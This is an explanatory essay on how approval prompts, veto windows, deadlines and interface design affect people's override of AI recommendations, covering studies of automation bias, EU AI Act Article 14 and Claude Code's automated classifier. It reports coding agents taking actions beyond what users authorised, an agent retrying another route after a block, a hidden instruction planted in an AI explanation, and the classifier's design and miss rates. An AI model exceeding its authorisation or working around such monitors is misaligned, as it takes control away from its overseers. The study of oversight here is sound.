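# How deadlines and accept-or-reject screens affect human override of AI recommendations

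## What an override is and how to measure one

Many AI systems recommend a decision or propose an action and let a person make the final choice. A pathologist may see a suggested reading of a tissue slide before signing a report, and a programmer may see a command that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks) is about to run. An override is the person's decision to reject or change the recommendation, or to stop the action. Developers and employers often treat the chance to override as a safeguard, but its value depends partly on the screen where the person sees the recommendation.

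An approval prompt is a screen that pauses a system until a person accepts or rejects one proposed action. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, includes an example. Before the agent runs the command `npm test`, the screen shows the command, the description "Run the test suite", a notice that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to a mode in which an automated classifier does the reviewing; or no.

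Three of the programmer's four possible answers let the command run. The programmer can also attach a comment, but after a yes, Claude Code runs the command before passing the comment to the agent. After a no, the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. In practice, a programmer who wants to change the proposal has to refuse it and explain why.

Finding grounds to refuse is harder. The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under that name, and the prompt does not display the script. The prompt would look the same if someone had altered the script, so a programmer who wanted to check would have to leave the prompt and open the file.

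### Acting on approval and acting unless stopped

Engineers described the basic arrangements long before coding agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles remotely and proposed ten levels of automation. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they were countering a popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the scale as guidance for designers. The list below shortens the paraphrase of all ten levels in the Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020).

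| Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole task |
| 2 | The computer offers options |
| 3 | The computer offers options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action; the person chooses whether to perform it |
| 5 | The computer performs the action if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer performs the action unless the person stops it within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person |
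| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and selects what information the person receives |
| 10 | The computer acts and determines whether the person receives any information |

Later versions differ on the lower levels. In the 2000 version, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) adapts from Parasuraman and colleagues, the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. Levels 5 and 6, which matter most here, are essentially the same in both lists. Level 5 is the approval prompt, and level 6 is the veto window, a limited time in which a person can stop an action before it goes ahead automatically.

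Approval prompts and veto windows differ in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. An approval prompt blocks the action until the reviewer answers, while a veto window lets it proceed once the time runs out. If the reviewer is away for an hour, the first may delay the project by an hour and the second may let a harmful command run. An approval prompt also records an explicit yes, even if the reviewer gave it little thought. When a veto window closes without a veto, nobody can tell from the log whether the reviewer looked and agreed or never looked.

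Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, separates the same two arrangements by the authority a supervisor gives a subordinate, either of whom may be a machine. Under "approval" authority, the subordinate cannot proceed until the supervisor approves a plan. Under "override" authority, the subordinate proceeds, perhaps after an agreed waiting period, until the supervisor steps in. Miller warns that the supervisor may not intervene in time, or may leave the system unstable by intervening. Experiments are needed to show how people perform in veto windows. Miller's use of "override" is narrower than the ordinary one, which also covers a person who answers no at an approval prompt.

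*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) draws a related distinction between complying with a decision the automation proposes and relying on an action it is already taking. In both cases, the danger is trust that does not match the system's reliability.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman calls the 1978 scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, along which more automation means less human control. He wants designers to seek high levels of both. Miller objects that the levels describe who has authority but give little information about the task. Claude Code, for example, runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking, but it asks about many others. When a programmer chooses "don't ask again" at the `npm test` prompt, a whole family of commands moves from level 5 to something like level 7, and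 the change lasts into future sessions on the same project. The description "a human approves the agent's actions" therefore omits which actions need approval and how long that requirement lasts.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals

Reviewers can err by accepting AI advice that is wrong, which is called over-reliance, or by rejecting advice that is right, which is called under-reliance. Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept. Whether an override is good or bad depends on the advice. A person who overrides everything has no over-reliance but also gets no benefit from the system.

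Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking, is one possible cause of over-reliance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two kinds of error it produces in clinical work. A clinician makes an error of commission by following incorrect advice despite holding information that contradicts it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alert. With a coding agent, commission would be approving a deletion when the folder named on the screen is plainly the wrong one, and omission would be overlooking a harmful command because no prompt appeared. The distinction is less clear with a veto window, where a person accepts a wrong action by doing nothing.

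A person who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so counting wrong acceptances does not by itself show automation bias. Researchers can address this by collecting one judgement before the person sees the advice and another afterwards. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated again with an AI's figure on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common form of DNA sequencing.

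That gave 560 estimates made with AI help. In 67 of them, participants switched from their earlier answer to the AI's side of the 25% line, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 wrong switches by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%.

The 38 wrong switches make up 7% of the 560 estimates and 57% of the 67 switches. The 560 estimates include many on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Neither percentage measures over-reliance in the usual sense, which is calculated as a share of all the cases in which the AI was wrong. Estimates of this kind also vary a lot between observers, and no group repeated the task without AI, so a few of the 38 may be people near the 25% line who would have crossed it anyway. On average, the AI did move participants' estimates closer to the true percentages, even though their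 switches across the 25% line were wrong more often than right.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each person moved towards the AI:

movement = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees an AI figure of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the AI's figure, for a score of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means they adopted it outright. The score measures the advice's influence, whether or not the AI was right. It requires an answer that can change by degrees, because an accept-or-reject prompt records only the two extremes.

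### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Two reviewers can catch the same share of dangerous commands for different reasons. One may be good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, while the other refuses nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for tasks in which people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes the ability to tell commands apart from a general tendency to refuse them.

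Here, danger is the signal and refusal is the response. Refusing a dangerous command is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Refusing a safe command is a false alarm. Each prompt gives the reviewer some impression of risk, and the reviewer refuses when that impression passes a threshold. A lower threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. Raising hits without raising false alarms requires better discrimination, which is how well the reviewer's impressions separate dangerous commands from safe ones.

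The standard measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2.5% becomes about −1.96. A reviewer who refuses safe and dangerous commands equally often has a d′ of zero, no matter how many they refuse.

If a new warning label in an interface makes people refuse more wrong advice but also more right advice, it may have made them warier without helping them see which advice is wrong. That wariness could still be worth having where accepting wrong advice would do serious harm.

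### A worked example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a coding agent sends a reviewer 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer approves 97% and refuses the other 30. A reviewer who refused all 10 dangerous commands and one who refused none of them could both have this approval rate.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
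| A | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 100% | 2.0% |
| B | 5 of 10 | 25 of 990 | 50% | 2.5% |
| C | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 0% | 3.0% |

Reviewers A and C have identical approval rates, even though A stops every dangerous command and C stops none. Careless refusal would usually produce C's record, because a person who refused 30 prompts at random would approve all ten dangerous ones about 74% of the time.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide. Reviewer A is right on 980 of the 1,000 commands. Someone who approved them all without reading them would be right on 990, despite letting every dangerous command through.

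Reviewer B could catch more dangerous commands by being more cautious. On the usual assumption that impressions of risk follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe commands and one for dangerous ones, B's d′ is about 1.96. With the same d′ and a lower threshold for refusing, B could catch about eight of the ten dangerous commands, but would then refuse roughly 130 safe ones instead of 25.

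So an approval rate alone does not show rubber-stamping. A flawless reviewer would have approved 99% of these commands, more than any of the three in the table. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and infers that many of them click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone is not enough to infer it. The rate becomes informative once we know how many commands were dangerous. If 100 of the 1,000 had been dangerous, a reviewer who refused only 30 would have let at least 70 dangerous commands through.

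Researchers still need to know which commands were dangerous and what the reviewer did with them. Experts can label a sample of past prompts, but dangerous commands are rare, and a small number of them can give a misleading estimate. A reviewer who catches half of all dangerous commands in the long run will catch anywhere from two to eight in most batches of ten. Researchers can get more cases by planting prompts whose right answer they know, as Anthropic did when it swapped a dangerous command into paid testers' sessions. Planting dangerous commands lets researchers measure the hit rate, the share of dangerous commands that reviewers refuse. To estimate discrimination, or how well reviewers tell dangerous commands from safe ones, researchers also need to know how often the same people refuse safe commands.

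It also helps to record the order of the prompts, because scrutiny can decline as a person answers many similar ones, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who stop paying close attention to what they are approving after clicking "approve" many times. An average over a whole day would hide the change in a reviewer who starts as A and ends as C. Response times are limited evidence of fatigue, since a one-second yes to `npm test` may come from inattention or from having seen the same harmless command two hundred times.

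### What designers can change

Designers control three features of the screen that could affect these rates: time, answer format and stated confidence. Time covers both deadlines and enforced delays. Answer format covers which replies a person can give and when the advice appears. An advice-first design shows the AI's answer before the person decides, while a judgement-first design withholds it until the person has made a first decision. Asking for that first decision is one example of a forcing function, an interface step that makes a person think before accepting advice. A confidence display shows how sure the AI is with a number, word or graphic. Its usefulness depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If a well-calibrated system marks a set of answers as 80% sure, about 80% of them are correct.

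Some people who think human approval often works badly would keep the reviewer and change the interface. Others would replace routine human approvals with automated checks and technical limits. A third view is that accepting quickly is often right, because checking advice from a usually reliable system is seldom worth the time.

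## The case for keeping the reviewer and changing the interface

People who would keep the reviewer and change the interface argue that the screen often leads reviewers to accept advice they could have recognised as wrong. A typical approval prompt shows an answer before the reviewer has considered the question and, as with `npm test`, makes accepting it much easier than checking it. If reviewers approve bad commands under those conditions, that is weak evidence of how well they could judge the same commands on a better screen.

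Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found this kind of unused ability in a nutrition task. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and the researchers made it misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people working without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the AI's wrong suggestion straight away.

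### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca and colleagues borrowed their remedy, forcing functions, from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. They tested three designs. In the deciding-first design, participants answered unaided, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the waiting design, they looked at an image of the meal for 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing it. In the asking design, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

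The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| Outcome | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost because of wrong suggestions. But they made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals, which suggests that people also made slightly worse use of good advice. The averages imply that people who saw advice at once picked the right ingredient on roughly 72% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with roughly 67% for people with forcing functions, a gap small enough to be chance.

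Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked less and trusted less. A company that chose its approval screen by user preference could therefore end up with one on which reviewers catch fewer errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants by "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. High scorers followed 77% of wrong suggestions without forcing functions and 57% with them. Among low scorers, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The team concluded that forcing functions mostly help people who like to think hard, and who were already better at the task.

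The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. When the AI was wrong, high and low scorers improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively. The gap between them appeared mainly on the harder test of also finding the best replacement. High scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while low scorers' ratings barely changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter forcing functions to people less inclined to effortful thought, and using them only on the few decisions where they are likely to change the outcome.

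### Judging before the advice appears

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice is appealing because the advice cannot sway that first decision. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether that protection lasts. They asked 150 people in Spain to rate the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low in each of three criminal cases, based on witness testimony. A fictitious AI gave assessments that matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and half judged it afterwards.

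In the third case, 66.2% of the judgement-first group, who had not yet seen the wrong assessment, judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of the advice-first group, who had. The judgement-first group's accuracy fell to 43.2% after they saw the assessment and could confirm or modify it. This was not significantly different from the advice-first group's 34.2% at the same step.

Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 began with the right answer and 32 ended with it. Only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, and the remaining 32 settled on "medium". The wrong assessment mostly made people less sure of what the witnesses had told them, so counting only wrong acceptances would miss most of the damage.

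A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, showed the same pattern. People who judged before seeing wrong advice made first judgements closer to the testimony, but they lost that advantage once they saw the advice. About 31% of the judgement-first group and 30% of the advice-first group then got all three misleading cases right. Correct advice had improved judgements in the first experiment, but the researchers found no significant benefit in the second.

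These results are less encouraging than those of the food experiment, where forcing functions improved final answers. They suggest that the first judgement is most useful if somebody keeps it. Agudo and colleagues propose that a person should decide first, the AI should then flag possible mistakes as a second opinion, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. That costs more than adding a step to a screen. It also depends on people having time to form a real first judgement, and a deadline could take that time away.

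Another objection is that people who have already decided may check the advice only when it contradicts them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then made a final choice. They spent 54% as much time on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

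The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to pick the wrong answer. Of the people who saw the explanation, 87% missed the instruction. It was the easiest case in the set, and all of them had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well.

Quickly accepting advice that matches your own judgement can be reasonable, since agreement between two separate judgements is some evidence that both are right. But sometimes the person and the AI make the same mistake. A programmer who already believes that a folder is unused has little reason to study an agent's explanation of why it is safe to delete. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice doesn't protect against a shared mistake, and may make the person more confident in it.

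When the AI disagreed with them, people could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what the AI would have scored alone. The longer someone had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it, so a design that encourages careful first judgements might also make people less likely to accept a correction.

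### Explanations can persuade without informing

Showing an AI's reasons should help a reviewer who disagrees with it notice when those reasons are poor. But reviewers may also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set income. Some saw only an AI's prediction. Others also saw an explanation written by a language model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, although only the neutral style produced a clearly significant increase over the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance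 of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some cases more.

Text explanations had a similar effect on participants with no experience of AI in a study by Spillner and colleagues. Those who read the explanations switched from a correct first answer to wrong advice 73% of the time, and from a wrong first answer to correct advice 77% of the time. The explanations made them much more willing to accept advice but didn't help them work out when they should.

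This is a serious problem for plans to fix approval prompts by adding a paragraph of reasons. It is less of a problem for the wider claim that the interface matters, since the wording on the screen did change what people accepted. These explanations also took a particular form, with each one arguing for a single answer.

### Evidence without a verdict

Tim Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that this form is the mistake. (He is not the Miller who wrote about delegation.) He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always recommends a decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Most decision-support systems resemble Bluster. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would work like Prudence.

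His example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to explore. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can then look at melanoma in the same way. The screen gives no recommendation to accept or reject. Designers of alarms and cockpit instruments make a similar distinction between displays that present information and displays that present instructions.

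Miller considers the forcing functions of Buçinca and colleagues an improvement, but says they only delay the machine's recommendation. The explanation still covers only the answer the machine recommends. He also doubts that designers should try to suppress quick intuition, because experts often use it to find good options. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An evaluative screen is meant to make that evidence easy to look for.

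*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working version for images, including skin lesions. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system calculated how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against each price:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | hypothesis) ÷ P(feature | any other hypothesis)]

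Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20% of other houses. Excellent construction is then three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is log 3, which is positive and counts as evidence for "high". A feature more common among the other houses would have a negative weight.

One group saw the AI's predicted price and the evidence bearing on it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the price it referred to. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction. The last column below is a rough estimate of discrimination from the group averages. It counts disagreement with the AI's prediction as a refusal, even for people who never saw the prediction.

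| Screen | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.3 |
| Evidence only, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.1 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.6 |

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with wrong predictions by almost the same amount as showing evidence on all three prices. But people who saw only the evidence, with no price attached, also disagreed with right predictions far more often, and their d′ suggests that they were no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. People who could compare the prices were better at this and took no longer, at about 18 minutes for the whole task.

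The benefit depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, and Le and colleagues chose houses so that it was wrong half the time. Suppose the same rates held for an AI that was right on 900 of 1,000 decisions. Replacing its prediction with evidence on every option would then prevent about 20 agreements with wrong predictions and cause about 60 disagreements with right ones. The two numbers would be equal if the AI were right about 76% of the time. People might behave differently with a more reliable system, and one prevented error can matter more than several needless disagreements. Still, withholding a good system's answer leads people to make some mistakes they would otherwise avoid.

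Evidence can also mislead. For one house, every feature pointed towards a medium price, and everyone who saw that evidence and explained their choice picked medium, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence", and the screen did nothing to guard against it.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options is unlikely to be less work. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person deciding has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise places evaluative AI in fields such as medicine and law. A programmer answering a hundred prompts in an afternoon makes frequent decisions and has little time to explore each one.

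### Protecting the reviewer's skills

Each of these experiments lasted only a short session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry that people who review AI agents' work for months get less practice at the work itself, and so become worse at recognising when an agent has done it badly. These reviewers also face repeated requests for approval from agents that produce plans, commands and reports faster than a person can follow them.

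Mitchell and colleagues build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which observed that automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails. They add a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that discourage checking, making the next reviewer's job even harder.

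The argument is plausible, but parts of it go beyond the evidence. Some of the support comes from programmers' own accounts and from research on related activities, such as writing essays with a language model. The feedback loop is presented as a risk, without measurements of its effect.

Their remedies go well beyond the approval screen.

| Type of support | What Mitchell and colleagues ask for |
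|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view first, choose whether and when to see the AI's output, answer probing questions at high-stakes moments, and verify consequential actions |
| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do without approval, review of related actions in one batch, automated pre-checks, and interfaces that direct attention to what matters |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking of review times, disagreement and requests for evidence; planted errors; audits; and checks on whether agents' output changes as reviewers tire |
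| Training | Regular work without AI, practice in spotting AI errors, and practice in noticing lapses of attention |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that share long or high-stakes reviews |
| Role design | Reviewers with relevant expertise, no personal benefit from approving, and rewards for scrutiny instead of output |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the data to judge performance, and reviewers who know someone is timing them might leave prompts open for longer.

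One of their suggestions is to ask reviewers what assumption an approval rests on. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tried something similar in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with errors planted in three of the plans. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most critical step changed or failed, a third answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

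People who answered the question about assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no question. Participants still rated the what-if question as more helpful. A further analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. So the experiment gives little reason to expect that adding such a question to an approval prompt will help people catch more errors.

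Mitchell and colleagues also answer critics who expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of a longer plan. To those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, they say that these tools still depend on the reviewer's attention, and that no interface can fully make up for fatigue after a long session. This is a significant concession, since they want to keep human reviewers. Two of the supports they ask for, automated pre-checks and limits within which an agent can act without approval, would help partly by giving people less to review.

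## The case for taking routine approvals away from people

Mitchell and colleagues would give reviewers less to review. Several companies that make coding agents have gone further and let software answer most approval prompts. They argue that people cannot make good security decisions dozens or hundreds of times a day in the middle of other work, and that requiring them to do so gives false assurance. Writing about the code editor Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak argue that asking permission too often creates its own safety problem, because people stop reading carefully. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that sends requests to a second agent instead of the user.

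People would still supervise under this arrangement, but mostly by watching and stepping in. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's figures on how often users interrupt its agent. New users, who approve actions one at a time, interrupt in about 5% of turns, while experienced users, who let the agent run, interrupt in about 9%. Anthropic's researchers concluded that rules requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The figures show that people who give up approvals keep intervening, but not whether they intervene in time.

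### Oversight as false assurance

The argument about false assurance predates coding agents. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly cannot do the oversight that the policies require. And because the policies assume people can, agencies adopt faulty or contested algorithms with more confidence than the safeguard warrants.

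One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion and on written warnings about the score's limits. In Green's view, such safeguards make an algorithm look acceptable without evidence that judges can correct its mistakes.

Human oversight can also shift blame from agencies and vendors to reviewers. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, officials faulted the investigators. An agency or vendor can answer almost any complaint this way, since a person always made the final decision. But the agency gave that person little chance of catching the error.

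The second flaw depends on the first, because if reviewers reliably caught an algorithm's errors, their presence would be a good reason for confidence. Someone who wants to improve the interface could therefore reply that Green's evidence comes from badly designed oversight. The food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues only partly supports that reply.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. He shares the coding companies' doubts about human reviewers, but he does not want governments simply to remove the person and keep the algorithm. Replacing a reviewer with a second algorithm would need the same kind of evidence.

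### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act takes a more cautious approach. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it.

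Only one part of Article 14 requires human confirmation before action. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another biometric feature, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, a company could in principle comply with good monitoring and a stop button, without an approval prompt for every decision.

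Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't explicitly require them to reduce it. A provider might therefore try to comply by adding a paragraph of warnings to the manual. They argue that courts should read the article as requiring measures that work, because it also says that oversight must be effective.

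The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen, but the organisation using the system controls how many cases each reviewer handles, how much training they get and how tired they are. A separate article requires that organisation to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention automation bias.

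Enforcement would be hard because one wrong acceptance seldom proves automation bias, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness threshold, yet a reviewer might still judge the process fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the time stamps of past decisions for lapses of attention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise finds no clear standard for when oversight counts as effective.

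Compared with Green's proposal, Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee, but doesn't specify how anyone would show that they do. Companies don't urgently need an answer yet, because an amendment delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and criminal justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Ordinary programming with a coding agent would not normally fall into either group.

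### How an automated check works

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in it by default. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, read-only actions still run without review, as do edits to files inside the project folder, which a programmer can inspect and undo later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow them.

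The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that an agent's arguments could lead the classifier to a bad decision. The experiments on explanations showed that human reviewers can be persuaded in much the same way. The classifier also doesn't see the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions hidden there cannot reach it directly.

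It works in two stages. A fast first stage checks each action and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic used 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions to measure how often the system blocked actions needlessly, and 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised to measure how often it missed dangerous ones.

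| Version | Safe actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cut needless blocks about twentyfold but also let more dangers through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not want it to overwrite the project's shared history.

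The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also can't be compared with a human miss rate, because some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had already caught the problem and refused the action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way, so a needless block often leads to a retry without interrupting the programmer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer for approval.

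### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for making this the default is an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded each tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

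The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

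Adding a person to review the commands that the automated check allowed would have brought the total stopped to 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked and about 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst on the commands where a second reviewer was most needed. People might pay even less attention if they knew that software had already approved everything they saw.

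Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Testers who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the drop. Tiredness cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Reducing the number of prompts would not, by itself, have made them good reviewers.

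### How far the experiment carries

With 1,053 people, the margin of error on the testers' 13.6% is about two percentage points either way, which is too small for sampling error to explain the result. It is much less certain that working programmers would do as badly.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so dangerous commands may have troubled them less than they would someone who had spent a year on a codebase. Approving such a command may even be reasonable in a disposable codebase used for an afternoon. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Even if programmers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would stop about 41%, less than half the automated check's rate.

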